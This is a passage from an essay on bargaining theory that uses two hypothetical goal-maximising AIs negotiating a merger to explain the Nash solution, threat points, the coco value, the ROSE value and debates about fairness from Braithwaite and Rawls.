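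Oesterheld's remedy is to choose weights that give every party the same expected gain from the compromise. On the usual scales, P's utility minus 0.6 must then equal T's utility minus 0.4, which gives paperclips 64% of the matter and each AI a gain of 0.2. The scales still matter, but less. If T doubled its numbers, paperclips' share would rise to 72%, so T would lose by exaggerating, but both AIs would still be better off than at war. The remedy works because it takes the payoffs from war into account, so it also gives P more for being stronger. If P's chance of winning rose from 60% to 75%, equal gains would give paperclips 83% of the matter.

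## How does the outcome of failed talks set the weights?

Giving P and T equal gains over war still left the division dependent on their utility scales. Choosing the split with the highest product of gains removes this dependence. If T doubles all its utilities, its gain and the product both double at every split, so the same split still has the highest product.

### The Nash solution

The rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. To apply it, P and T look for the split x at which

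(√x − 0.6) × (√(1 − x) − 0.4)

is highest. The product is 0.033 at an even split and 0.040 at 64%, and it peaks at 0.041 when paperclips get 60.9% of the matter. P's utility is then 0.78 and T's is 0.63.

The rule needs a disagreement point, even though it needs no common scale. If T adds seven to all its payoffs, its payoff from war also rises by seven, and the subtraction cancels the change. Without a payoff to subtract, T could move the peak just by adding a constant.

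Nash didn't start from the product. He started from conditions that he thought any deal between two equally skilled, fully informed and rational bargainers should meet, and showed that only the product meets them all:

- Changing the scale of either party's utility makes no difference to the deal.
- No other possible outcome is better for both parties.
- If swapping the two parties leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, they gain equally.
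- If some options disappear but the agreed outcome is still possible, it remains the agreed outcome.

Nash defended the last condition by arguing that two people who think a deal is fair should be willing to promise not to consider some of the alternatives.

He proves this by measuring each AI's gain in units of what it gains at the 60.9% split, so that this split is worth 1 to each of them. In these units, no possible outcome has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of the 60.9% split would have a product of gains above 1, so the 60.9% split wouldn't have the highest product. Every possible outcome therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has the point (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If everything in the square were possible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1).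 Removing the outcomes that aren't possible leaves (1, 1) available, so by the last condition it remains the solution.

Nash limited this paper to situations in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. A war breaks that condition. The calculation still works as long as the payoffs from war stay fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, and neither AI can change them to get better terms.

### The weights come out of the bargain

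The proof also connects the Nash solution to merging. In Nash's units, the Nash outcome gives both parties the same gain and maximises the sum of their gains. Changing units is the same as changing weights, so there are weights on the original scales for which the Nash outcome makes the weighted gains equal and maximises their sum.

To find them, divide 1 by each AI's gain. P gains 0.180 over war and T gains 0.225, which gives multipliers of 5.54 and 4.44. Scaled to add up to one, they are 0.555 and 0.445. A successor with these weights chooses the 60.9% split. Other weights also lead to efficient splits, but the weighted gains are then unequal:

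| Weight on P | Share of matter for paperclips | P's weighted gain | T's weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.555 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.600 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

As P's weight rises, its weighted gain goes up and T's goes down, so the two gains are equal at only one weight. P gets the larger weight even though it gains less from the deal, because it has less to lose if the talks fail and T therefore has to give up more to satisfy it.

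Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, turned this property into a general test. An outcome is acceptable only if the parties' utilities can be scaled so that it is both efficient, meaning the total is as high as possible, and equitable, meaning the parties share the profit equally. The test also works for larger groups, and the game theorist Robert Aumann lists Nash's solution among its applications. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* compares Shapley's weights to exchange rates between currencies. It also reports that Menahem Yaari later called the efficiency condition utilitarian and the equity condition egalitarian.

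The comparison with exchange rates seems apt, because the rate comes out of the trading and traders don't need to agree beforehand on what a dollar is really worth in yen. In a later version of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, Shapley describes comparisons of utility as a "derivative concept" in the theory of bargaining, and here they derive from the frontier and the odds of war. If P's chance of winning rose to 80%, paperclips would get 82% of the matter and P's weight would be 0.68, even though neither AI's goals had changed.

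Nash's own example shows the same thing with household goods. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and each of them puts a number on every item. The product of their gains is highest when Bill keeps the box and swaps everything else for the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so their weighted gains are equal if one of Jack's units counts as much as 2.4 of Bill's. A successor that used this rate and gave each item to whichever man valued it more after weighting would make the same swap. With equal weights, it would leave the ball with Bill.

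The parents would use the product once, to find the outcome, and then build a successor with the weights that lead to it. The successor would maximise a weighted sum rather than a product, because Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum and products don't average properly over gambles.

### How much depends on the rule?

P could accept the odds of war as the starting point and still reject Nash's rule. Critics most often attack his condition about disappearing options, because it ignores how much each party could have hoped for. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different solution from four axioms, replacing that condition with a requirement that a party never does worse because its opportunities have improved. Under their solution, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made without leaving the other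 worse off than with no deal.

P could gain at most 0.317 over war, by taking 84% of the matter, and T could gain at most 0.4, by leaving P with 36%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 57% of its maximum gain. Paperclips then get 60.7% of the matter, almost the same as the 60.9% under Nash's solution.

The two rules can also give different splits. Suppose thumbtack factories could never use more than 40% of the matter. The split that gives paperclips 60.9% is still possible, so the Nash solution doesn't change. But T's largest possible gain falls from 0.4 to 0.23, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives paperclips 68%. T could complain that it lost about seven percentage points because the limit ruled out splits it wasn't going to get anyway. P could answer that T is no longer giving up very much. I don't think either argument is obviously wrong, and the two AIs would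 have to settle the disagreement some other way.

Attitudes to risk can matter more than the choice between these rules. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) points out that the outcome in Nash's theory depends on how the parties feel about gambles between possible deals and the disagreement point. If T valued matter in proportion to its amount, and so no longer disliked gambling, the Nash solution would give paperclips only 48%, because T would be less afraid of using its army, even though the army would be no stronger.

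Nash's symmetry condition rules out differences in bargaining skill. If we drop it, each gain in the product can have its own exponent, and a larger exponent means more bargaining power. Suppose the AIs use their odds of winning a war, 0.6 and 0.4, as exponents, and that failure is worth nothing to either of them. They then maximise P's utility to the power 0.6 times T's utility to the power 0.4, which gives paperclips exactly 60% of the matter. This matches the 60-40 mix from the handshake story and is close to the 60.9% that follows from treating war as the disagreement point. But Nash's argument gives no reason to use the odds of winning a war as exponents, and a disagreement point of (0, 0) ignores what each AI could expect to get from the war.

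### Deadlock, departure and breakdown

Nash's 1950 theory leaves out offers and counteroffers, but in 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a model in which two parties take turns proposing a deal. If one party accepts the other's proposal, the talks end and the deal takes effect. If it refuses, it makes its own proposal one period later. Both parties are impatient, so a deal is worth less to them the later it comes. There is no final round, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

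Suppose each period of delay reduces the utility of any deal by a tenth. P opens by asking for 55% of the matter. T accepts, because 45% now is worth as much to it as the 55% it could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next period. P has a small advantage from going first, which shrinks as the time between offers gets shorter. If a delay reduces utility by only 1%, P can ask for just 50.5%, and as the delay approaches zero, the share that goes to paperclips approaches half.

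P might announce that it will never take less than 70%. T can ignore this, because if T refuses and asks for 55%, P will do better taking the remaining 45% than waiting. The model assumes that a party believes a threat only if the other would want to carry it out when the time came. With utilities like P's and T's, this assumption leaves a single equilibrium.

Differences in impatience can determine the exponents, which Nash's theory leaves open. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues show that when offers follow each other very quickly, each party's exponent is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future. If P's discount rate were two thirds of T's, P's exponent would be 0.6 and T's would be 0.4, provided that the square roots also describe how the AIs trade matter against delay. Paperclips would then get 60% because P is more patient, and the odds of war wouldn't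 affect the split.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects models of this kind to Nash's theory. It considers two reasons for the parties to settle, their impatience and the risk that talks will break down. In both cases, the result approaches the Nash solution as these pressures become negligible, but only with the right disagreement point. For P and T, choosing that point means deciding what counts as a failure of the talks: a permanent deadlock, a war that one of them walks out and starts, or a war that starts by accident.

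In the walkout case, either AI can go to war after refusing an offer, and deadlock gives both nothing. Without the option of war, two equally patient AIs would split the matter evenly, giving P a utility of 0.71. War would give P only 0.6, so its stronger army doesn't increase its share. If P threatens to fight unless it gets 61% of the matter, T can refuse, because P would rather keep talking and take half than go to war.

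At odds of 80%, P would rather fight than accept half. T then has to offer P 64% of the matter to keep it from leaving, because √0.64 = 0.8, but T doesn't have to offer more. An outside option therefore sets a party's minimum payoff, and it has no effect unless the party would otherwise use it.

The table compares this with the Nash solution when war is the disagreement point.

| P's chance of winning | Share that P values as much as war | P's share if war is the disagreement point | P's share if war is an option to leave |
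|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 36% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 72% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 82% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% | 92% | 81% |

When war is only a way to leave the talks, P gets either half the matter or just enough to keep it from fighting. In the last two rows, T gets the entire surplus from peace, even though it is much weaker. P's share switches from one to the other at odds of 70.7%, the same point at which P began to refuse the even split given by the neutral scales. Below those odds, hard bargaining between two selfish AIs leads to the same weights as an impartial rule.

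The odds matter again if war could start by accident. Suppose each refusal might cause the talks to collapse and fighting to begin. Binmore and colleagues show that when this risk is high relative to the discount rate, the disagreement point moves to the breakdown payoffs, here 0.6 and 0.4, and P gets close to 61%. When the discount rate is much higher than the risk, the disagreement point moves to deadlock and P gets close to half. If the rate of collapse equals the discount rate, the disagreement point is halfway between them, at (0.3, 0.2), and P gets 54%.

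War is also the right disagreement point if both AIs can make final demands. In a model that Nash published in 1953, two parties simultaneously name the utility they want. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. Every efficient deal that both prefer to disagreement is an equilibrium, so the model alone barely narrows down which deal they will reach. Nash then made the parties slightly unsure which pairs of demands are compatible. With this change, a party that asks for more gains more if the deal goes through but runs a higher risk of losing the deal. As the uncertainty shrinks, any equilibrium that still offers a chance of agreement approaches the Nash solution.

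Some evidence supports the view that outside options act as floors. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested this view against the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution, and report that it predicted the outcomes well in comparison. But the theory is sensitive to small changes in the rules. In the version above, P has to listen to an offer from T before it can leave, so T always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Avner Shaked found that if a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the other party believes a threat to leave. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten also reached very different conclusions about outside options, using a model that isn't strictly comparable.

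I don't know which of these accounts would fit two actual AIs. The example also makes deadlock unusually bad, because it assumes that nobody can use any of the matter until there is a deal. Two AIs with their own territory could keep making paperclips and thumbtacks while they argued, much as a firm and its workers may each have some income during a strike. Suppose P holds 60% of the matter and T holds 40%, and each has to spend half of its holding on defence during the dispute. Deadlock is then worth 0.30 to P and 0.20 to T, and the Nash solution gives paperclips 55% of the matter. P's advantage now comes from what it already owns, and its chance of winning a war has no effect unless P would rather fight than take this deal.

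### Can standards of comparison follow power?

So far the weights have come from a single negotiation. Over many generations, a society might instead develop a shared standard for comparing one person's gain with another's, and then use it without bargaining each time. Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who doesn't know whether they will be P or T, needs such a standard. In *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, Binmore treats Harsanyi's thought experiment as a stylised version of a fairness norm that evolved along with the human race. People use the norm by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and social evolution shapes the preferences they bring to this. Binmore expects these preferences to become the same for everybody, which would give people a common standard for comparing utilities.

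If bargaining power is one of the forces behind this evolution, the standard could come to reflect it. A society of many Ps and Ts might settle its disputes by a shared standard with equal weights. If the Ps could get 61% of the matter by bargaining, they would have a reason to ignore a standard that gives them half, and a standard that the stronger side ignores may not last. Weights of 0.555 and 0.445 would be more stable, because they would give the Ps what they could get by bargaining. Later generations might consider these weights fair without knowing that they came from each side's odds in a war.

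Binmore's wider theory assumes that people care only about themselves. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright argues that this assumption forces Binmore to claim that hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough to punish anyone who didn't cooperate. Seabright objects that if monitoring already made everyone cooperate, a sense of justice would have given nobody an advantage, which makes it hard to explain why people evolved one.

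A similar worry applies to standards that follow power. If a standard only repeats what the parties would have agreed to anyway, it isn't clear why they would need it. It may save them from haggling, or help them settle on one of several deals they could all accept. That might be reason enough for people who deal with each other every day to keep a standard. But P and T, who are meeting for the first time and plan to merge only once, have no shared standard.

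## Does the capacity to threaten decide the merged agent's values?

The Nash solution gave paperclips 60.9% of the matter because P and T expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 from war, and neither AI could change those numbers. In practice, each AI can choose at least part of what it will do if the talks fail. If T changes its plans so that failure would hurt P more, the disagreement point changes, and so do the successor's weights.

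### Choosing a fallback

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory to situations in which threats matter. In the first stage of the model, each party chooses an action and commits to carrying it out if they reach no agreement. The parties' payoffs from carrying out both actions become the disagreement point. In the second stage, they bargain from that point and reach the Nash solution.

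Both parties can predict the second stage, so each judges a fallback by the deal it will lead to. T therefore looks for the plan that gets it the most matter in the bargain, even if another plan would serve it better in a war. A plan can get T more matter by being bad for P.

The weights show how much damage to itself T should accept. At the 60.9% split, weights of 0.555 for P and 0.445 for T make the two AIs' weighted gains over war equal. Suppose T adopts a plan that makes war worse for both. If P's weighted war payoff falls by more than T's, P's weighted gain from the old split becomes larger than T's, and the Nash solution moves matter towards T until the weighted gains are equal again. Since 0.555 is about 1.25 times 0.445, T benefits whenever a plan lowers its own war payoff by less than 1.25 units for every unit it lowers P's.

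Nash also derived this solution from axioms, which Treutlein sets out. Under one axiom, removing a party's options never makes it better off, so acquiring a weapon can never hurt T. Under another, each party does at least as well in the full game as it would with some pair of fixed fallbacks. Together with conditions like those in the 1950 paper, these axioms lead to the Nash solution with threats as the disagreement point.

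### A weapon that nobody fires

Suppose T gains a means of destruction that would change the payoffs from war from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.3). Using it would cost T 0.1 and P 0.4, which is well inside the limit. The AIs now look for the split that maximises

(√x − 0.2) × (√(1 − x) − 0.3),

and paperclips get 45.7% of the matter instead of 60.9%. P's weight in the successor falls from 0.555 to 0.479. P's utility drops from 0.78 to 0.68 and T's rises from 0.63 to 0.74, although neither AI has destroyed anything. The successor inherits a weapon it has no use for, and it will make more thumbtacks than paperclips because T once had that weapon.

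The result depends on how the damage falls on the two sides:

| What happens if the talks fail | Payoffs (P, T) | Share of matter for paperclips | Weight on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary war | (0.6, 0.4) | 61% | 0.56 |
| T's weapon hurts P badly and T a little | (0.2, 0.3) | 46% | 0.48 |
| T's weapon hurts P badly and leaves T with nothing | (0.2, 0) | 58% | 0.54 |
| T's weapon destroys everything | (0, 0) | 50% | 0.50 |
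| T's weapon ruins P and costs T nothing | (0, 0.4) | 34% | 0.42 |

Even a weapon that would leave T with nothing improves T's terms slightly. The fourth row is the scorched-earth option from the values handshake story, and it cancels P's military advantage completely. P would have no reason to make the same threat, because an even split is worse for P than what it gets when the fallback is an ordinary war. The power to threaten therefore differs from the odds of winning, and here it benefits the side with the weaker army.

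Suppose P has a weapon too. Using it alone would change the payoffs of an ordinary war from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.1). If both AIs used their weapons, the payoffs would be (0.1, 0.05). The table gives paperclips' share of the matter for each pair of commitments.

| | T commits to an ordinary war | T commits to its weapon |
|---|---|---|
| P commits to an ordinary war | 61% | 46% |
| P commits to its weapon | 68% | 52% |

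P and T each get more by committing to their weapons, whatever the other does, so both commit. They then bargain under the threat of a war that would leave them both with almost nothing, and they end up with a fairly even split.

A defender of merging can accept all of this and still argue that the AIs avoid the war, because they only have to predict what each weapon would do and adjust the weights. But the defender can then no longer claim that the weights follow from the parties' goals or even from their chances in an ordinary war.

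The threat also has to be one that T would carry out. T gets 0.4 from an ordinary war and 0.3 from using its weapon, so once the talks have failed it would rather fight the war. If T is still free to choose then, P can ignore the weapon, and paperclips get 60.9% as before. Treutlein points out that the theory assumes the parties can commit to such actions, and doubts that it suits bargaining between humans, who often can't commit credibly. An AI might commit more credibly, perhaps by giving control of the weapon to a simple machine that fires it if no successor is running by a certain date. P would have to inspect the machine and believe that T couldn't switch it off. If both AIs can build such a machine, each has a reason to finish first.

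Nash's model has since gained some theoretical support. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, formalise a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about which equilibrium the parties would reach. They then apply similar reasoning to parties who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off setting. This helps T only modestly, because a merger happens once. The result might matter more if the AIs could keep hurting each other during a long negotiation.

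### Side payments and the coco value

The calculation is simpler when the parties can pay each other in something like money, where each unit one party gives up is a unit the other gains. The parties then choose whatever makes their total payoff largest and divide it with side payments. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, show that the major theories of bargaining with threats all give the same answer when two fully informed parties can make such payments. This answer is called the coco (cooperative-competitive) value.

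To calculate it, let s be the largest total the parties can achieve together. Let d be the largest lead over the second party that the first can guarantee itself when the second tries to keep that lead as small as possible. The lead is the first party's payoff minus the second's, and it can be negative. The coco value is then

- (s + d) / 2 for the first party;
- (s − d) / 2 for the second party.

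Suppose two parties have a total of s dollars to divide and would get f₁ and f₂ without a deal. If they split the surplus, s − f₁ − f₂, evenly, the first party gets f₁ plus half the surplus, which equals (s + f₁ − f₂) / 2. For a given s, this depends only on the difference between the two fallback payoffs, so the first party gains as much by lowering the other's fallback by a dollar as by raising its own by a dollar.

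*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, a working paper on the same theory, describes three earlier papers that had the parties choose threats first and then applied a bargaining rule to the result. One used Nash's rule, one used equal gains and one used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In one version of the example, T lost about seven percentage points because of the choice of rule. With side payments, all three rules split the surplus evenly, so the choice of rule makes no difference and the threats determine who gets more.

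P and T can make side payments of this kind if both value matter in proportion to its amount, so their payoffs always total 1 when they merge. If war would give P 0.6 and T 0.4, paperclips get (1 + 0.6 − 0.4) / 2, or 60% of the matter. If T's weapon lowers those payoffs to 0.2 and 0.3, paperclips get 45%. The weights are equal in both cases because the frontier is flat, so the threat changes the split through the tie-breaking rule.

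An advantage in threats can be hard to spot. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which two parties seem to be in the same position. Each cell lists the first party's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second party chooses left | Second party chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First party chooses top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| First party chooses bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

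Each party's best payoff is 2, and each can guarantee itself an average of 0 without the other's help. The largest total is 3. If the first party chooses top, it finishes one unit ahead whatever the second party does. With s = 3 and d = 1, the coco value gives the first party 2 and the second party 1, whereas an even division would give them 1.5 each.

The coco value also depends on how much a threat would hurt the party that makes it. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, both parties get 3 unless the first party spoils the arrangement, which leaves it with 0 and the other with 1. Spoiling would lose the first party 3 and the second only 2, so the first party gains nothing from the threat and both still get 3. An older measure that Shapley proposed depends only on what each party can guarantee itself, and it gives the first party 4 and the second 2. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this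 a mistake because the threat isn't credible.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor imagines a party that gains an option that doesn't affect its own payoff but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid. The option increases the party's lead by $1,000, so the party should be able to demand $500 for leaving it unused. Diffractor objects that such a rule rewards everyone for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other, even if nobody ever uses them.

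Larger groups give some spoilers even more leverage. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a large number of people who can produce nothing unless an official approves. The official's position is worth 25% of the total output. If two officials must both approve, their positions are worth 42% together, but if either one's approval is enough, they are worth only about 8.5%. Punishment reduces the value of the threat, so if a single official expected to be penalized half of the lost output for refusing approval for no good reason, the position would be worth only about 6%. In a merger of many AIs, any AI that could ruin the result for everyone else would resemble the official, even if it brought few resources.

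### Worse off than without a deal

T's weapon still leaves P better off than an ordinary war would, at 0.68 compared with 0.6. A more effective threat can remove that benefit. If T could ruin P at no cost to itself, as in the last row of the first table, P would get a utility of 0.58 from the merger. P would accept because T's commitment means that refusing would leave P with nothing. But P would have done better if the two AIs had been unable to make deals and had fought an ordinary war.

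Treutlein shows that the same thing can happen without a war in the background. The benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither party could gain by changing only its own action. In Treutlein's example, both parties get 3 in the equilibrium. The second party has another action that would lower its own payoff to 2 and the first party's to −3. It would never take that action for its own sake, but as a fallback the action is valuable:

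| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, with no deal | 3 | 3 |
| Nash solution if the equilibrium is the fallback | 4 | 4 |
| Payoffs if the second party carries out its threat | −3 | 2 |
| Nash solution if the threat is the fallback | 2.5 | 4.75 |

If the fallback is the equilibrium, the deal gives each party one unit more than the equilibrium would. If the fallback is the threat, the first party ends up with half a unit less than it would have had without negotiation. Both deals are efficient.

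This weakens a common argument for merging, that each party must gain from a merger because it could have refused. P does gain compared with refusing, but T has made refusal worse in order to get better terms. The prospect of a deal can make the threat worth preparing. If T could collect nothing from P, by merger or otherwise, the weapon would only make a war worse for T.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

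Philosophers argued over threats of this kind long before anyone proposed merging AIs. In a 1954 lecture published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) tried to find a fair way to divide the evenings between two neighbours who disturb each other's playing, a jazz trumpeter called Matthew and a classical pianist called Luke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes him as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of ethics.

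Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke prefers silence to both playing. So if they fail to agree, Matthew can play his trumpet every evening and suffer less than Luke does. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke gets, or about 60% of the playing time.

Braithwaite built on an arbitration scheme by the game theorist Howard Raiffa. Suppes's *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958) explains the scheme. For every pair of actions, it measures how much better off Luke is than Matthew. It then treats this relative advantage as the object of a contest, in which Luke tries to increase it and Matthew tries to reduce it. The arbitrator moves both men to the best outcome that preserves the resulting relative advantage. The coco value follows the same procedure, with a contest over the difference followed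 by cooperation.

The scheme needs a common scale for the two men's utilities, and Braithwaite proposed one. He assumed that if one man switched from his most cautious strategy to its opposite while the other stayed cautious, both would benefit equally. Suppes admired the attempt but found the defence of this assumption too dependent on geometry, and doubted that it would do much to persuade two quarrelling musicians. Luke could reject the arbitrator's scale for the same reason P could reject a neutral normalisation.

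Other rules give Matthew an even larger share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, the Nash solution to the musicians' bargaining problem gives Matthew 13/14 and Luke 1/14, and a solution based on proportional gains gives them 16/23 and 7/23.

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, thought the mistake came well before the choice of rule, in letting threats affect the division at all: "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." If Luke had minded the noise less than Matthew did, Luke would have had the threat advantage. Rawls made the result more extreme by changing the instruments, so that Luke plays violin sonatas and Matthew plays jazz drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing. Under Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to drum whenever he liked.

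Rawls instead proposed that people agree on principles before they know which disputes they will face. The same principles would bind them in future cases, so nobody could safely propose one that favours loud instruments. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls extended the point to political power, wealth and natural talents. He argued that fair terms between free and equal people must eliminate the bargaining advantages that history has given some of them.

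This is a good objection to calling Matthew's share fair, but it would be hard to use against an armed AI. Rawls's account assumes that the parties are close enough in power that none can normally dominate the others. P and T also know too much about their own positions, as they did with the neutral scales, and they may have no sense of fairness for Rawls to appeal to.

### Will threats set the weights, and should they?

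Rawls accepted game theory as an account of how rational but amoral egoists might behave, and sometimes of how people do behave. He objected only to the further claim that the result is fair. Likewise, someone could believe that T's weapon will cut P's weight in a merger to 0.479 and also believe that it shouldn't.

In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, their method puts a value on the position of an official who might demand bribes. They suggest using the method to study which laws and penalties would reduce the temptation. The 25% figure does not imply that the official deserves a quarter of what everyone else produces.

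A more serious defence of the moral claim comes from a tradition, going back to Hobbes, that treats morality as an arrangement for everyone's benefit. If morality must leave everyone better off, it seems that it must offer the strong at least what they could get without it. This gives P some claim to a utility of 0.6, which P would get by fighting. It gives T a weaker claim to the gains from its weapon. Without a deal to influence, T would fight an ordinary war and get 0.4, so the extra 15 percentage points of matter come from a plan that T has adopted only for its effect on P.

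However, P shouldn't be too confident about this argument. Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome counts as the default. If the default is an ordinary war, T is an extortionist. If the default is a world in which neither AI has an army and each controls half the matter, P also received part of its original 60.9% in exchange for not attacking. The AIs would have to agree on a default before they could agree on who was making threats, and each would prefer a different default.

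The predictive claim does not depend on agreement about fairness. In the published version of their paper, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) call it reasonable to expect that parties who can make side payments will maximise their total and divide it according to their threat powers. This is plausible for parties who can commit and who treat each other's commitments as fixed. But it is a conclusion from a model, and it assumes that the target of a threat gives in.

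Diffractor thinks this assumption makes the fallback suspicious. The party making the threat chooses its fallback because it expects a deal, not because the fallback would be a good response to a breakdown. If talks sometimes fail, it will wish it had committed to something else. A commenter on Diffractor's post defends the threat, arguing that an agent that chooses its policy in advance should commit to a threat if doing so leads to better results overall, even though it would regret the commitment when it has to follow through.

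Whether T gains from making a threat therefore depends on how often P gives in. Suppose T could be sure of the 60.9% split, with a utility of 0.63, if it made no threat. If it commits to its weapon instead, it gets 0.74 when P accepts the new terms and 0.3 when P refuses. The threat raises T's expected utility only if P accepts at least 74% of the time. If P could convince T beforehand that it would refuse more than 26% of the time, T would do better to leave the weapon out of the negotiations.

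## Can threats be kept out of the weights?

T's weapon cut P's weight in the successor because in Nash's theory a party's fallback is whatever it commits to, which is also true of the coco value. Both rely on the axiom that gaining options never makes a party worse off. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor argues that a rule can't resist threats unless it drops this axiom, and uses the game of Chicken to show why the axiom is doubtful. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve, which is good for the driver without a wheel. If that car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that its driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option would leave that driver worse off.

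The same goes for weapons. P might reasonably compensate T if some accident of nature had locked T into firing, but that doesn't mean P should pay T when T could have done something else.

### A fallback worth carrying out

Diffractor first suggests starting from a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing, and sharing the gains over that fallback. The table applies this to the two weapons from the last section. Each cell lists P's payoff if the talks fail, then T's.

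| | T fights an ordinary war | T uses its weapon |
|---|---|---|
| P fights an ordinary war | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| P uses its weapon | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |

Whatever T does, P gets more from fighting an ordinary war than from firing its weapon, and the same is true of T. So an ordinary war is the only fallback that passes the test. Paperclips then get 60.9% of the matter, the same share as if nobody had built a weapon, instead of the 52% they get when both AIs commit to firing.

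Diffractor proposes a correlated equilibrium. A shared random signal, like a traffic light, assigns each party an action, and neither can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the parties don't use a signal to coordinate their actions. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium.

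There may be many equilibria, though. Suppose that after bargaining breaks down, each AI can either advance into a disputed region or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If only one advances, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both advance, they get 0.1 each. "P advances, T holds back" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If the fallback is the equilibrium that favours P, the Nash solution gives paperclips 72% of the matter. If it is the other equilibrium, paperclips get 28%, and if the AIs toss a coin to decide who advances, paperclips get half. P and T therefore have to bargain over the fallback, and the range in dispute is nearly as wide as the one they began with.

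Larger groups add another problem, because the value of leaving depends on what the others do next. The remaining AIs might stay together or fight one another, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between these assumptions.

A commenter adds that the proposal gives parties a reason to change their preferences before the talks. T would only have to make itself get a little more than 0.1 of enjoyment from firing for the weapon to become its honest best reply. The commenter considers this a minor concern, since other bargaining rules also reward parties for misrepresenting what they want. The commenter also suggests using whatever happens when bargaining actually breaks down. That might work for parties with a long record of failed negotiations, but P and T have none.

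### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, for parties who can make side payments. A hypothetical coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover picks an action and pays the other to reply in the way that maximizes their combined payoff. The payment only has to leave the other as well off as a selfish reply would, and the first mover keeps the rest. The second mover can then suggest that they both switch to the best joint plan, guaranteeing the first mover what it would have extracted anyway and keeping whatever is left. A party's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two results of the coin toss.

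Let s be the largest total the parties can reach together, and let e₁ be the most the first party can extract by moving first. To find e₁, take each of its actions in turn, work out the largest total that the other's reply could produce, subtract the most the other could get for itself, and keep the best result. Define e₂ in the same way for the second party. The ROSE value is then

- (s + e₁ − e₂) / 2 for the first party;
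- (s − e₁ + e₂) / 2 for the second party.

The coco value has the same form, but with the lead that the first party can guarantee itself in place of e₁ − e₂.

In the table of weapons, suppose that P and T each value matter in proportion to its amount, so that s = 1. If P moves first and fights an ordinary war, T's best reply for itself is worth 0.4 and the total is 1, so P can extract 0.6. If T moves first and fights an ordinary war, it can extract 0.4. T's weapon would reduce what P could get alone from 0.6 to 0.2, so T could give P less for its cooperation. But it would also reduce the total from 1 to 0.5, leaving T with 0.3, so T does better without it. Paperclips therefore get (1 + 0.6 − 0.4) / 2, or 60% of the matter, compared with 52.5% under the coco value.

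Diffractor proves that the rule is the only one that satisfies five conditions when one party has all the actions and the other can only pay. The conditions are that nobody gets less than it could guarantee itself, the outcome is efficient, duplicate actions make no difference, the acting party never loses by gaining actions, and it gains nothing from a threat that it has no wish to carry out for its own sake. In this case, the acting party gets what it could have had without a deal, and the payer keeps the whole surplus. One reader objected that a baker whose only options are to hand over a loaf or throw it away would get a cent for it. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before buying the flour, but a party that has already paid its costs when the talks begin does badly.

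When both parties have several actions, the axiom about extra options fails, and Diffractor has no equally convincing proof that the rule is the only one possible.

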